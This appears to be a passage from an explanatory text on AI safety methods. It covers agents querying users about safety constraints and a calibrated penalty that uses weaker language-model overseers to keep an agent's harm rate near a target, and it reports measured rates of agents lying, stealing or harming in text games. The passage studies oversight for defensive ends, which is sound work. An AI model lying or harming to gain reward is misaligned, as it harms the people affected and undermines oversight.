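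The agent may then ask one question about at most k features. For each possible question, it calculates how much better another question of the same size could have turned out, in the worst case over what the user would allow, and it asks the question with the smallest difference. Zhang and colleagues tested this method in 1,500 random 6×6 gridworlds with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to walk on. The method found the best question whenever they could check by exhaustive search, and it took less time than the search. A greedy method did about as well when k was small. Their method's advantage over the others was greatest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

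The test relied on one safe path that never crossed a carpet, so the robot always had something it could do without permission. A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), drops this assumption. Its robot tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. This setting is closer to the kitchen example, where the robot cannot bake until the owner lets it use the flour.

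Choosing the question approximately does not make the agent less safe, because it still changes only what the user has allowed, but a poor question leaves it with a less efficient policy. The agent can ask only about features in its model, so with either method it would not ask about the owner's photographs if no feature represents them.

### Calibrating a penalty from observed harm

A designer who can observe harm as it happens can adjust the penalty instead of the reward class. Overman and Bayati develop this approach in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026. They keep the form of AUP's penalty, but replace the attainable values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models or simple safety checks, and the no-op with a safe default action. The agent picks the action with the highest task score minus λ times this penalty. Afterwards,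 the designer observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where α is the average loss the designer will accept and η is the step size. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and harmless steps gradually relax it.

To see why this controls the average, add up the updates from step 0 to step t. The total loss equals α(t+1) + (λ_{t+1} − λ₀)/η. Above some value λ̄, the penalty outweighs every possible gain, so the agent always chooses the default. The default causes no loss, and λ then falls. It can therefore never rise above λ̄ + η, as long as it starts below that value, which gives

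average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1).

The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary, but it can take many steps to become useful. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the second term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 1,100.

Overman and Bayati tested the method in text-based games in which the player can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Five overseers, each using a weaker language model than the agent's, scored each action. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

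| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates were close to the targets. With a target of 15 percent, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty. The differences in reward are uncertain because the standard deviations ranged from about 7 to 13. Rates also stayed close to their targets in a separate test on programming tasks.

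This guarantee requires a default action that is known to be safe and someone who can recognize harm when it occurs, but it does not require a list of features, a model of the environment or a class of rewards. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates some noise and delay in the feedback about harm.

Overman and Bayati's method differs from a worst-case limit mainly because the agent learns from harm only after causing it. A target of 5 percent allows 50 harmful steps in 1,000, and 50 minor lies count the same as 50 irreversible disasters if the designer assigns them equal losses. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A worst-case limit applies before the agent acts, even in a new situation, but only for rewards in the class and only if the model is accurate.

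A designer could combine the two by setting a strict limit on the worst-case loss and calibrating a penalty for frequent, minor harms that people can observe. Using the set distance as the calibrated penalty would be less reliable. The proof requires every action other than the default to have a positive penalty, but deleting the photographs does not change the feature set, so its penalty would stay at zero no matter how many times the designer observed the harm and raised λ.
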